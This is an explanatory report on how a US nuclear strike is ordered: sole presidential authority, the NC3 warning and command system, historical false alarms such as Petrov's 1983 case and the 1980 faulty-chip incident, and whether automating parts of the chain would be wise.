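# How the United States Orders a Nuclear Strike, and Whether Computers Should Make It Faster

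## Who can order a nuclear strike and what the command system must do

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order goes to a military command post and then to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, and people along the way check it before carrying it out. The process must be fast because a missile from Russia can reach American territory in about half an hour, but the checks are also needed because one mistaken or forged order could start a nuclear war. Computers process information far faster than people do, and some strategists have proposed giving them part of this work. Whether that is wise depends on what each person in the chain is there to do.

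There is no red button on the president's desk, as Knight-Boyle points out in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists. Many people got that idea from films. A military aide stays near the president with the "Football", a briefcase that holds strike options and communications equipment. The president also has the "biscuit", a card with a code that proves the president's identity. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon then turn the president's spoken choice into the Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted message for the crews.

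### Sole authority

Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and no one else has to consent. This policy, called sole authority, began as a restraint on nuclear use. In July 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall approved the directive sent to the air force to drop atomic bombs on Japan. It listed four possible target cities and included an order to drop more bombs as they became ready. President Harry Truman did not stop the directive. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

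That changed on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, and Marshall wrote back by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had just offered to surrender, which was probably part of the reason. The Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, also recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

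The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then moved the production and custody of the bombs from the Army to a civilian commission whose members the president appointed. Custody mattered because the early bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised military custody with Truman, who replied that he did not propose to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. The first formal statement of sole authority came on 16 September, when the National Security Council, the president's senior committee on foreign and defence policy, adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. These left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the Chief Executive, "when he considers such decision to be required".

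The main argument for giving the president sole authority over nuclear strikes has changed. Truman wanted that authority so that generals would not use the bomb needlessly. Knight-Boyle argues that the usual defence today is that one person can order a strike quickly when it is needed. Proposals to automate part of the chain for speed rely on this later argument. A faster order does not serve Truman's aim of having an elected civilian restrain the use of a uniquely destructive weapon.

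Accounts differ on how firm the legal basis is for the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. Knight-Boyle describes it as largely a tradition of policy, usually justified in law by the Commander in Chief clause. President John F. Kennedy seems to have held something like the second view. He told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's: "History had given him this power."

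The disagreement changes little in practice. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order, though officers may question whether it is lawful. Allies have no veto either. In 1950 Truman refused to give British prime minister Clement Attlee a written promise of consultation, and his successors accepted only agreements that left them free to act alone in an emergency. For some decades, presidents authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to limit a president's power to strike first, but the basic rule that the president decides has stood since 1948.

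Only the president can order a US nuclear strike. The Pentagon most recently restated this publicly in November 2024, when it told Congress that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The statement appeared in an unclassified report on President Joe Biden's employment guidance, the classified document that sets out what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Each new president either keeps or replaces this guidance.

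New nuclear employment guidance is on the way. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic public statement of nuclear policy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). The Pentagon is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. According to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026), that review will feed into the new guidance, and the law requires the executive branch to send Congress a summary of the changes 60 days before they take effect. Colby's public remarks in August dealt mostly with more limited strike options. But he also said, in a speech covered by Breaking Defense (2026), that the new look at the guidance concerned the defence secretary's authorities and the responsibilities of the commander of US Strategic Command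 (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces and strike plans. That could mean some rearrangement of roles below the president. He announced no change, and in late November two senators were still asking for a classified briefing (Defense Daily, *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*).

### The forces that carry out the order

The United States can deliver long-range nuclear weapons with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers. After ordering a strike, the president can recall only the bombers, which can turn back until they release their weapons. No one can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch.

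Submarines, bombers and land-based missiles also differ in their chances of surviving a first attack. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and many would probably survive. Bombers survive if they have left their bases in time, which a president can order early in a crisis. Missile silos are fixed, and an enemy knows their locations. To be sure of using the missiles in them, a president would have to launch after warning of an attack and before the warheads land. This is called launch under attack, and it accounts for much of the time pressure in the command system.

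The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system an even more serious danger than damage to the weapons. If the president cannot communicate with a submarine that has survived an attack, the president cannot order it to fire.

### NC3, and the rule of always and never

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of people, equipment and procedures that warns the president and carries an order to the forces. Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) counts more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, landlines and radios. The services added these piece by piece from the 1950s onwards as new threats and weapons appeared, with no overall design, and many are now old. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that maintaining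 and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034 will cost $154 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The Pentagon assigns NC3 five functions:

1. Situation monitoring: gathering and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces, from sensors, commanders, intelligence and open sources.
2. Planning: preparing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
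3. Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
4. Force direction: carrying out decisions to use, stop using or disable the weapons, and preventing any use without authority.
5. Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they stay ready.

Cortino and Murphy warn that these steps, which are sequential on paper, would overlap in a crisis as people tried to reconcile conflicting information under time pressure.

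All five must meet a requirement that officials shorten to "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a valid order from the president, even with half the network destroyed. No weapon may ever go off without such an order, whether by accident, through a fault or because someone acted alone. Deterrence depends on the "always" requirement, since an enemy who thought he could prevent the president from ordering a strike might be tempted to try.

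A measure that helps one half can easily hurt the other. Until 1997, Knight-Boyle notes, some American submarine crews that had lost contact with their commanders still had the technical means to launch their missiles. This helped with "always", because an enemy who destroyed Washington could not be sure of having stopped the submarines, but it hurt "never", because only discipline and procedure prevented a cut-off crew from launching without authorisation. In 1997 the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to all submarine-launched missiles, which took that ability away. This reduced the risk of a rogue or mistaken launch, but a submarine that never hears from its commanders can no longer retaliate, even if the president wanted it to.

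Some improvements avoid the trade-off. Better warning and sturdier communications made it easier for presidents to take back the authority they had delegated to commanders, because their own orders were now more likely to arrive in time. A sturdier radio link helps "always" and does little harm to "never". The question for any computerised step is whether it works like the radio link or strengthens one goal by weakening the other.

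### Who wakes whom

The political scientist Peter Feaver, a former National Security Council official, divides nuclear decisions into those where the military wakes the president and those where the president wakes the military.

In the first kind, sensors have picked up what looks like an attack. Long-range missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the American coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to launch under attack, detection, assessment, the conference with advisers, the decision and the launch all have to fit inside that time. According to the Congressional Research Service, some outside analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The actual time would depend on where the missiles came from and how soon someone reached the president.

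In the second kind, there is no incoming attack, and the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, which American policy permits in "extreme circumstances". General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that this is most likely in a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary or a regional war that has grown beyond what anyone expected. The order would go through the same command post and steps, but without an incoming missile to set a deadline, advisers would have time to object and lawyers would have time to review the plan.

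The case for a faster order therefore applies almost entirely to the first kind, and to only part of it. A president warned of an attack can also wait, because surviving submarines and any bombers already in the air could strike back later. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher points out that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that the United States need not rely on launch under attack. She adds that most analysts now think miscalculation, or escalation out of a conventional war, is more likely than a massive surprise attack. Defenders of launch under attack reply that having the option strengthens deterrence even if no president ever uses it. Both claims can be true. The ten-minute decision is the hardest case the system has to handle, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal one.

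### Where a computer could come in

A machine could take over any of three tasks in ordering a nuclear strike. It could assess whether an attack is under way, who launched it and how large it is. It could decide whether and how to respond. Or it could transmit the decision, which means turning it into an authentic order and getting that order to the weapons. An order is computerised if a machine replaces people in at least one of these tasks.

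Errors in assessment, decision and transmission have different consequences. A machine that assesses wrongly misinforms the president but leaves him the choice. If a machine decides wrongly, there may be no one left to refuse. An error in transmission directly violates the always/never requirement, because either a real order fails to arrive or a false one gets through.

According to Dumbacher, most of the current modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital equipment and does not necessarily add machine learning. She expects machine learning to be used in planning, combining intelligence data and early warning. All of these come before the president's decision, which American policy reserves for a human. Her main worry is therefore that artificial intelligence could feed wrong information into the system.

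Three phrases are used to describe how much control people should keep over a machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may step in. With the human "out of the loop", it acts with no one approving or supervising. Suppose a computer has concluded that an attack is real and has a response ready, but the president cannot be reached. The missiles would launch if he were only on the loop, but not if he were in the loop, because the machine would then need his approval.

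The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, promised to keep a human in the loop at every step critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision on nuclear use. That promise covers assessment and transmission as well as the decision itself. It does not specify how much the human must contribute, so a president with a few minutes to approve a computer's conclusion, and no way to check it, would still formally be in the loop.

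## Detecting an attack, alerting the president and catching false alarms

A warning of attack would reach the president through satellites, computers, radars and a conference call that adds increasingly senior people. The first minute or so is almost entirely automated. After that, people have to judge whether the warning is real, and the machines have raised false alarms several times.

### From launch to the first assessment

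A ballistic missile is easiest to spot while its engines are burning. The US Space Force runs a group of satellites called the Space-Based Infrared System, whose sensors can detect the heat of a large rocket engine anywhere on Earth. According to Knight-Boyle, the satellites would detect a launch almost instantly. Ground stations process the data and pass it to three command centres: the National Military Command Center, STRATCOM's headquarters in Omaha, and the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs.

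Much of the processing is already automatic. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe software that issues an alert when a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold. Other programs calculate where each missile is heading and how long it has left to fly, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help tell a real attack from a false alarm.

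Events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile's exhaust on an infrared sensor. If people set the threshold low enough to catch every launch, the computers will also report things that are not launches, but if they set it much higher, the computers may miss a missile. Senators Hart and Goldwater, whom the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate a run of false alarms, called this balance "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

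Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then study the data, judge whether an attack is under way, and tell their commanders how confident they are. During the Cold War, according to an older account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, launch data arrived at NORAD automatically, but the officer in charge contacted the sensor sites directly before telling the other command posts whether North America was under threat. This check of the computer's summary against its source proved very important.

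### Why radar has to confirm what satellites see

Radar provides a second check on whether an attack is real. The United States has five large warning radars, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. Knight-Boyle estimates that they could identify intercontinental missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch site. They would detect a missile sooner if a submarine launched it from near the coast.

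An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning engine, while a radar sends out radio waves and times the echo from a solid object. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to the satellite, but it will not produce the radar track of a warhead in space. A piece of old rocket falling out of orbit may cause a false alarm on radar, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. Two infrared satellites of the same design might both mistake the glint for a plume. Engineers call the use of two different kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology", and Hart and Goldwater described it as a critical feature of the warning system.

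Accounts differ on whether an alarm has to wait for the radar. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. Knight-Boyle, who interviewed General Kehler and the former Pentagon official Greg Weaver, writes that the president could hear of a possible attack minutes after launch and could decide to respond before the radars had reported anything. Both accounts may be right if commanders can start calling people on satellite data alone while treating the attack as unconfirmed. Waiting for the radar could use up a third of a missile's half-hour flight, and so a third of the president's time to decide whether to launch before impact.

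### The conferences that lead to the president

Kehler describes the alerting of leaders as a "graduated set of activities." Advisers first try to confirm what the sensors have detected. More senior officials then join the call, and the president joins only if they think it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center would probably bring the president in immediately. The command center would call the White House Military Office, which would find the president and connect him to a secure line. Some people who have worked in the system say the first notice could be as informal as a call to the president's mobile phone, but Kehler and Weaver describe a formal procedure.

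The best official figures on how often these conferences take place are more than forty years old. Hart and Goldwater counted those held from January 1979 to June 1980, when there were three levels of conference.

| Conference | Who took part and why | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts, to deal with harmless launches, other heat sources and changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
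| Missile display, possible threat | The same officers, to evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to determine the threat and take first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

The duty officers and NORAD's commander handled almost all of the 147 possible threats without calling in anyone more senior. None of the alarms led to a missile attack conference, and as of October 1980 no one had ever convened one.

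Sources differ slightly on the number of threat assessment conferences. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level. The senators' figure of four is probably correct.

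A radar error, a computer error, a Soviet training exercise and a broken chip set off the first four threat assessment conferences. The exercise took place in March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands. The sensors correctly detected the missiles, and the people on the call had to work out where they were going. William Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the range of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom was the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, and his memos record several of these calls.

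### When a sensor mistakes what it sees

On 5 October 1960, a new radar station at Thule in Greenland mistook echoes from the Moon for a missile attack. The station was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar chain that the Air Force completed in 1961, according to Cortino and Murphy. The radar's pulses took about two and a half seconds to reach the rising Moon and return, and the computer interpreted the late echoes as objects much closer to Earth. The warning reached NORAD's headquarters, where, by the usual account, officers soon doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Accounts are vague about how many minutes this took. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

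The United States did not yet have a network of warning satellites to check the radar against. Instead, the officers reasoned that Moscow was unlikely to start a nuclear war while its leader was in an American city. No one had given the computer that information.

By October 1979, officers could check a warning against other sensors. At four in the morning on 3 October, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected what looked like a missile from a submarine. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. The object was part of an old rocket in a low, decaying orbit. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. They decided against a higher-level call with Brzezinski and the defense secretary because no second radar had confirmed the track and the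 predicted time of impact was passing. Odom, listening on the telephone, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The National Security Archive published his memo with other records of the alarms in *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

A rocket launch can set off a nuclear alarm even when it has been announced in advance. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. On their screens the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high up and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Within minutes the radar crews could see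 that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

Analysts still disagree about how dangerous this was. Some consider it the closest any leader has come to launching because of a false alarm. Others doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered a launch, because relations with the West were good and a single rocket made little sense as an attack. The alarm certainly went higher up the chain of command than any of the American ones in the Senate's count, and someone could have prevented it by passing on a letter.

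### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

The most famous false alarm was on 26 September 1983, at a tense time in the Cold War. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow where the Soviet military monitored its warning satellites. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), drawing on an earlier newspaper report, recounts that the computer reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that more than twenty minutes passed before he could be certain he was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

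Petrov judged the alarm false for two main reasons. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, but the warning system showed only five, and radar had not confirmed them. The lack of radar confirmation was a much better reason than the small number of missiles. An attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could respond might well have begun with a few missiles, so an officer who relied on the number in another case could have dismissed a real attack.

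*The Man Who Saved the World*, a short account by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, concludes that Petrov's decision may have prevented a nuclear war. Other accounts are more sceptical, including *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by PIR Center, a Russian research institute. Writers disagree about what would have happened if he had said that the alarm was real, but no one seriously disputes that he made the right call under great pressure.

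Petrov had no power to launch anything. The computer had automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and at least three command centres stood above his, ending with the General Staff. The sceptics argue that one of them would have recognised the mistake. They also argue that Soviet forces did not plan to launch on warning alone. In their view, a warning could at most have led the leadership to issue a preliminary command to ready the forces, and missiles would have left their silos only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders who heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate.

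The sceptics have the better case on procedure, but procedure does not settle what frightened leaders would have done, and Petrov could not have known that either. The evidence supports only the claim that a person corrected a computer at the first of several stages, which is less than the popular account claims. The correction still matters because the satellites' designers were especially proud that computers, not people, did the assessment.

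### When the sensors are right and the computers are wrong

Some false alarms began in the equipment that processes sensor data and distributes the results. In June 1978, a computer error in a late-stage warning radar led to a threat assessment conference that lasted from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered an attack very unlikely from the start because this radar was among the last in the sequence. Incoming missiles should already have set off other sensors.

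The alarm early on 9 November 1979 looked far worse, with warning screens showing 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way to North America, according to the National Security Archive. UPI (2019) describes alarms going off at several defence sites at once. Someone had fed a test scenario for a Soviet attack into the live NORAD computers. *False Alarm*, a memorandum for Carter, explains that the system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

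Officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president, and fighter aircraft took off. But the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that there was no attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats a well-known story that Brzezinski received a call in the middle of the night telling him that a Soviet attack was coming. Others have since questioned whether that happened on this occasion. There is some reason for doubt, because a threat assessment conference did not normally include him.

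The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. GAO thought this should prevent a repeat of the same error, since no one would have to run tests on the live system. Seven months later, a different fault caused another false alarm.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines anyway, because they would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack. The screen cleared and then showed a launch of land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the National Military Command Center's screens also showed missiles, but in different numbers.

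Hart and Goldwater traced the problem to a single faulty chip, which cost 46 cents according to what GAO told a congressional committee in 1985. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip, part of the equipment that put the messages together, began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of its outgoing messages.

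People at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. They had three reasons:

1. The sensors had not detected any missiles.
2. The numbers did not change in the way they would during a real attack.
3. Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

Strategic Air Command could check the first point because it received data directly from the satellites and one type of radar, as well as NORAD's processed version. Without the direct data, its staff would have had to rely on the telephone. The duty officer at the National Military Command Center still called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the standard response, after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

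NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the system produced another false attack warning. Bomber crews started their engines again. Afterwards NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a display of everything it sent out. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told the officer to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data first, under most conditions.

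Officials disagreed about how serious these events were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that starting a bomber's engines is far from ordering it to attack, and a commander can easily reverse it. But a Soviet observer who saw American bombers preparing to take off would not have known about the chip. An official at the State Department (1979) made a similar point after the November alarm, asking whether Americans would not worry about a similar false alert on the Soviet side. He also wrote that such alarms were not rare, and that the complacency about how people handled them disturbed him.

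After the staff recognised that the data behind the June alarm were false, there was "an air of confusion" at the command posts. The senators worried about what would have happened if a real attack had followed while the staff were still looking for the fault. False alarms can therefore weaken both halves of the always/never requirement. They might provoke a launch when there is no real attack, and they can also distract people or make them more likely to dismiss a true warning.

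Better equipment has not eliminated false alarms. By 1985 NORAD had dealt with several known faults, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events continued.

The false alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 was a failure of the system for alerting the public, which is separate from the one that alerts the president, so it does not belong on this list. During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent a message to people's phones warning of an incoming missile. The message terrified many people, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. No satellite or radar had reported a missile, and the military's warning system worked normally.

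### How likely is an alarm to be real?

A warning system can be very accurate and still give mostly false alarms. This happens because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a few errors can outnumber them. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to calculate the effect. If *p* is the probability of an attack on a given day, *d* is the probability that the system detects an attack, and *f* is the probability of a false alarm on a day without one, then:

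probability that an alarm is real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary day, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives one false alarm every ten years. Over ten million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 2,740 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 2,840 alarms, or about 3.5%, would be real.

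In a crisis, a president should take the same alarm much more seriously. If the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, ten million days would include 10,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 9,900. The number of false alarms would stay about the same, so about 78% of alarms would be real. A president who launched in response would still have more than a one in five chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A crisis might also produce more false alarms, because there would be more exercises, more missile movements and more people looking for signs of an attack. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the share of alarms that were real would fall from 78% to about 27%.

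A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable if it is independent of the first. Suppose it also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms a false alarm only 1 time in 1,000. On ordinary days, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 3 of the 2,740 false ones. An alarm confirmed by both sensors would be about 97% likely to be real, compared with 3.5% for the first sensor alone.

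The word "independent" is doing most of the work here. Imagine that both sensors send their data through the same software, and that a fault in the software can make it look as if both have detected an attack. The second sensor cannot catch that error, because the fault has replaced its data too. The share of false alarms that come from the shared fault then determines how much the second sensor is worth:

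| Share of false alarms caused by the shared fault | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | about 97% |
| 1 in 100 | about 77% |
| 1 in 10 | about 26% |
| All | about 3.5% |

Even if only one false alarm in ten comes from the shared software, the second sensor loses most of its benefit, and if they all do, it adds nothing. An operator who saw two matching warnings and did not know about the shared fault would be far too confident that an attack was real.

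Real warning systems have had faults of this kind. Errors in NORAD's computers and communications, not the sensors, led to two of the four threat assessment conferences in the Senate's count, one in November 1979 and one in June 1980. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. The example also assumes only one false alarm in ten years, while the real systems of that time produced four serious ones in eighteen months. At that higher rate, and with the same daily chance of attack, only about 1 alarm in 740 would have been real.

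No one knows the true daily probability of a nuclear attack, so the president could not just put the numbers into the formula. But the calculation does show that a separate way to check the original data makes an alarm more likely to be real, while faster processing does not. The separate check lets someone discover that the computer is reporting missiles no sensor has detected.

Hart and Goldwater similarly recommended keeping the officers who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those responsible for responding, because the two tasks require different judgements under extreme pressure. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, although no one they spoke to disagreed. This separation would be harder to preserve if one computer system both assessed the attack and prepared the response, since an error in the assessment would carry over directly into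 the response.

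## The president's decision and who can question it

The president can order a nuclear strike without asking for advice, and he does not have to follow any he gets. But he cannot launch one alone, because senior officers have to pass on his order, and the law requires them to refuse if it is illegal. Former officials and outside experts disagree about how well this would work. Much depends on whether the officers have time to ask questions, and a warning of attack would leave them very little.

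### From emergency conference to decision conference

If sensors detect what looks like an attack, the president first joins an emergency conference, where advisers tell him what they know and discuss how he might respond. If he wants to consider nuclear options, the call becomes a nuclear decision conference, the formal procedure for choosing an option, checking that the order comes from the president, and passing it on. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center would start and run this conference.

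The defence secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the STRATCOM commander and legal advisers would normally take part. The STRATCOM commander would probably explain the strike options, and the others would comment if the president asked. The president might be speaking from the bunker under the White House, from an aircraft or from his car. In an emergency, any of his advisers might be out of reach.

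Accounts differ on whether the president has to consult anyone. Kos and Gibbons (2025) write in *A Sobering Duty*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the conference would necessarily come before an order, which creates a "de facto requirement to consult". Knight-Boyle stresses that the president could choose not to ask for advice. Both can be true, because the president has to contact a command post to give an order, which puts officers on the line, but he does not have to let them advise him.

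General Mark Milley, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the chairman's role in a memorandum to Congress in September 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that the chairman joins the decision conference to help authenticate the order and to make sure the president is "fully informed" about what a launch would mean. The chairman is in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command", so he can explain and advise but has no power to approve or block the order.

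The president's freedom to ignore advice can also prevent a war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and secret diplomacy instead. In 1954, some of President Dwight Eisenhower's officials were considering nuclear strikes in Vietnam to help the French, and he told them they "must be crazy". In both cases the president was the cautious one, whereas people who want a check on the president usually imagine a reckless president with cautious advisers.

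### The football and the black book

The football began as a way to carry paperwork. Burr (2025), an analyst at the National Security Archive, credits the idea to Edward Beach, a military aide in Eisenhower's White House. By 1957 naval aides were carrying a locked satchel. It came to hold draft proclamations for a national emergency and documents authorising the emergency use of nuclear weapons, but no list of strike options for the president to choose from.

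Early in 1962 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs how he could start a nuclear strike without first going through the Pentagon's staff, and what he would say to the officers in its war room. In 1963 they produced a handbook to the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the national plan for nuclear war. The handbook, later known as the "black book", set out the attack options and estimated how many people each would kill, with cartoons and colours to make them easier to understand. President Lyndon Johnson disliked the arrangement and wanted to hand the responsibility to the Pentagon, but he eventually accepted it.

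A major or lieutenant commander usually carries the football, which now weighs 40 pounds or more. It holds the black book, the communications equipment and information on emergency procedures. The book lists options for the targets, weapons and timing of an attack. A former aide to President Bill Clinton compared the book to a breakfast menu at Denny's, an American diner chain.

This arrangement works only if the aide and the president stay together, and they have been separated several times. President Gerald Ford once left the football on his aircraft when he arrived at an economic summit. Clinton drove off from a NATO meeting without his aide, who walked back to the White House. After a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981, Reagan's car rushed him away, leaving the aide at the hotel. Kos and Gibbons found no public evidence that any of these lapses caused serious danger. Since Jimmy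 Carter's presidency, the vice president has also had a football as a backup in case the president dies or cannot act.

### How a strike option gets into the book

Officers prepare the strike options long before a crisis, starting from the president's employment guidance. The defence secretary turns this into more detailed guidance, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs uses to write instructions for the commanders. Planners then choose targets and match a weapon to each, based on the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power and on how well protected the target is. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict as the planners work. Finally, senior officials approve the options and brief the president.

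STRATCOM keeps revising the plans after that. Weaver gives the example of an option to attack Russian missile silos. If Russia dismantled some silos under a treaty, the planners would remove those targets, and they could add any new silos Russia built.

For much of the Cold War, the military did not give presidents the options they had asked for. Kennedy wanted alternatives to all-out nuclear war, and Strategic Air Command added some to the plan, but few people took them seriously. When officers briefed Nixon, the smallest option used 1,750 nuclear weapons. He formally ordered more limited options in 1974, but the revised plan of 1976 did not include them, and Carter asked again in 1980.

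Secrecy was part of the problem. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official who worked on nuclear targeting from 1981, later wrote that military planners routinely told the defence secretary's civilian staff that they had "no need to know" the details of the plan. His office could not compare the plan with the president's guidance until 1985, when it took over responsibility for targeting. He and his team then made sure that Reagan had options for truly limited strikes.

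This history shows how much power the people who write the menu of strike options can have. A president with less than ten minutes to decide cannot check whether the options match the guidance he signed years earlier, and can only choose from them or do nothing.

If the president has more time, STRATCOM can prepare a new option during the crisis, a process called adaptive planning. The command began developing it in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and at first it took months to tailor a generic plan to a specific threat. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that planners can now build a strike with a few weapons relatively quickly. The planners could not design a strike with hundreds of weapons for an entirely new purpose in the middle of a crisis.

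Kehler used to make his staff practise on scenarios that their guidance did not cover, because he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown the danger of planning only for what people expect. A new plan produced through adaptive planning still needs a legal review, although a faster one than usual. Lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, in the defence secretary's office and on the Joint Staff would all examine it before the president saw it. Adaptive planning is therefore most useful in a regional war or a slow crisis, and would probably be of little help if missiles were already on the way.

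### How presidents have prepared

Presidents have taken office with very different amounts of nuclear knowledge. Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb when he became president, while Carter had trained in reactor technology as a naval officer. Most were briefed on nuclear command before or soon after taking office, and Kos and Gibbons found that the war plans horrified many of them. Eisenhower told an aide that what he had heard frightened the devil out of him. Reagan wrote in his diary that one briefing described a sequence of events "that could lead to the end of civilization".

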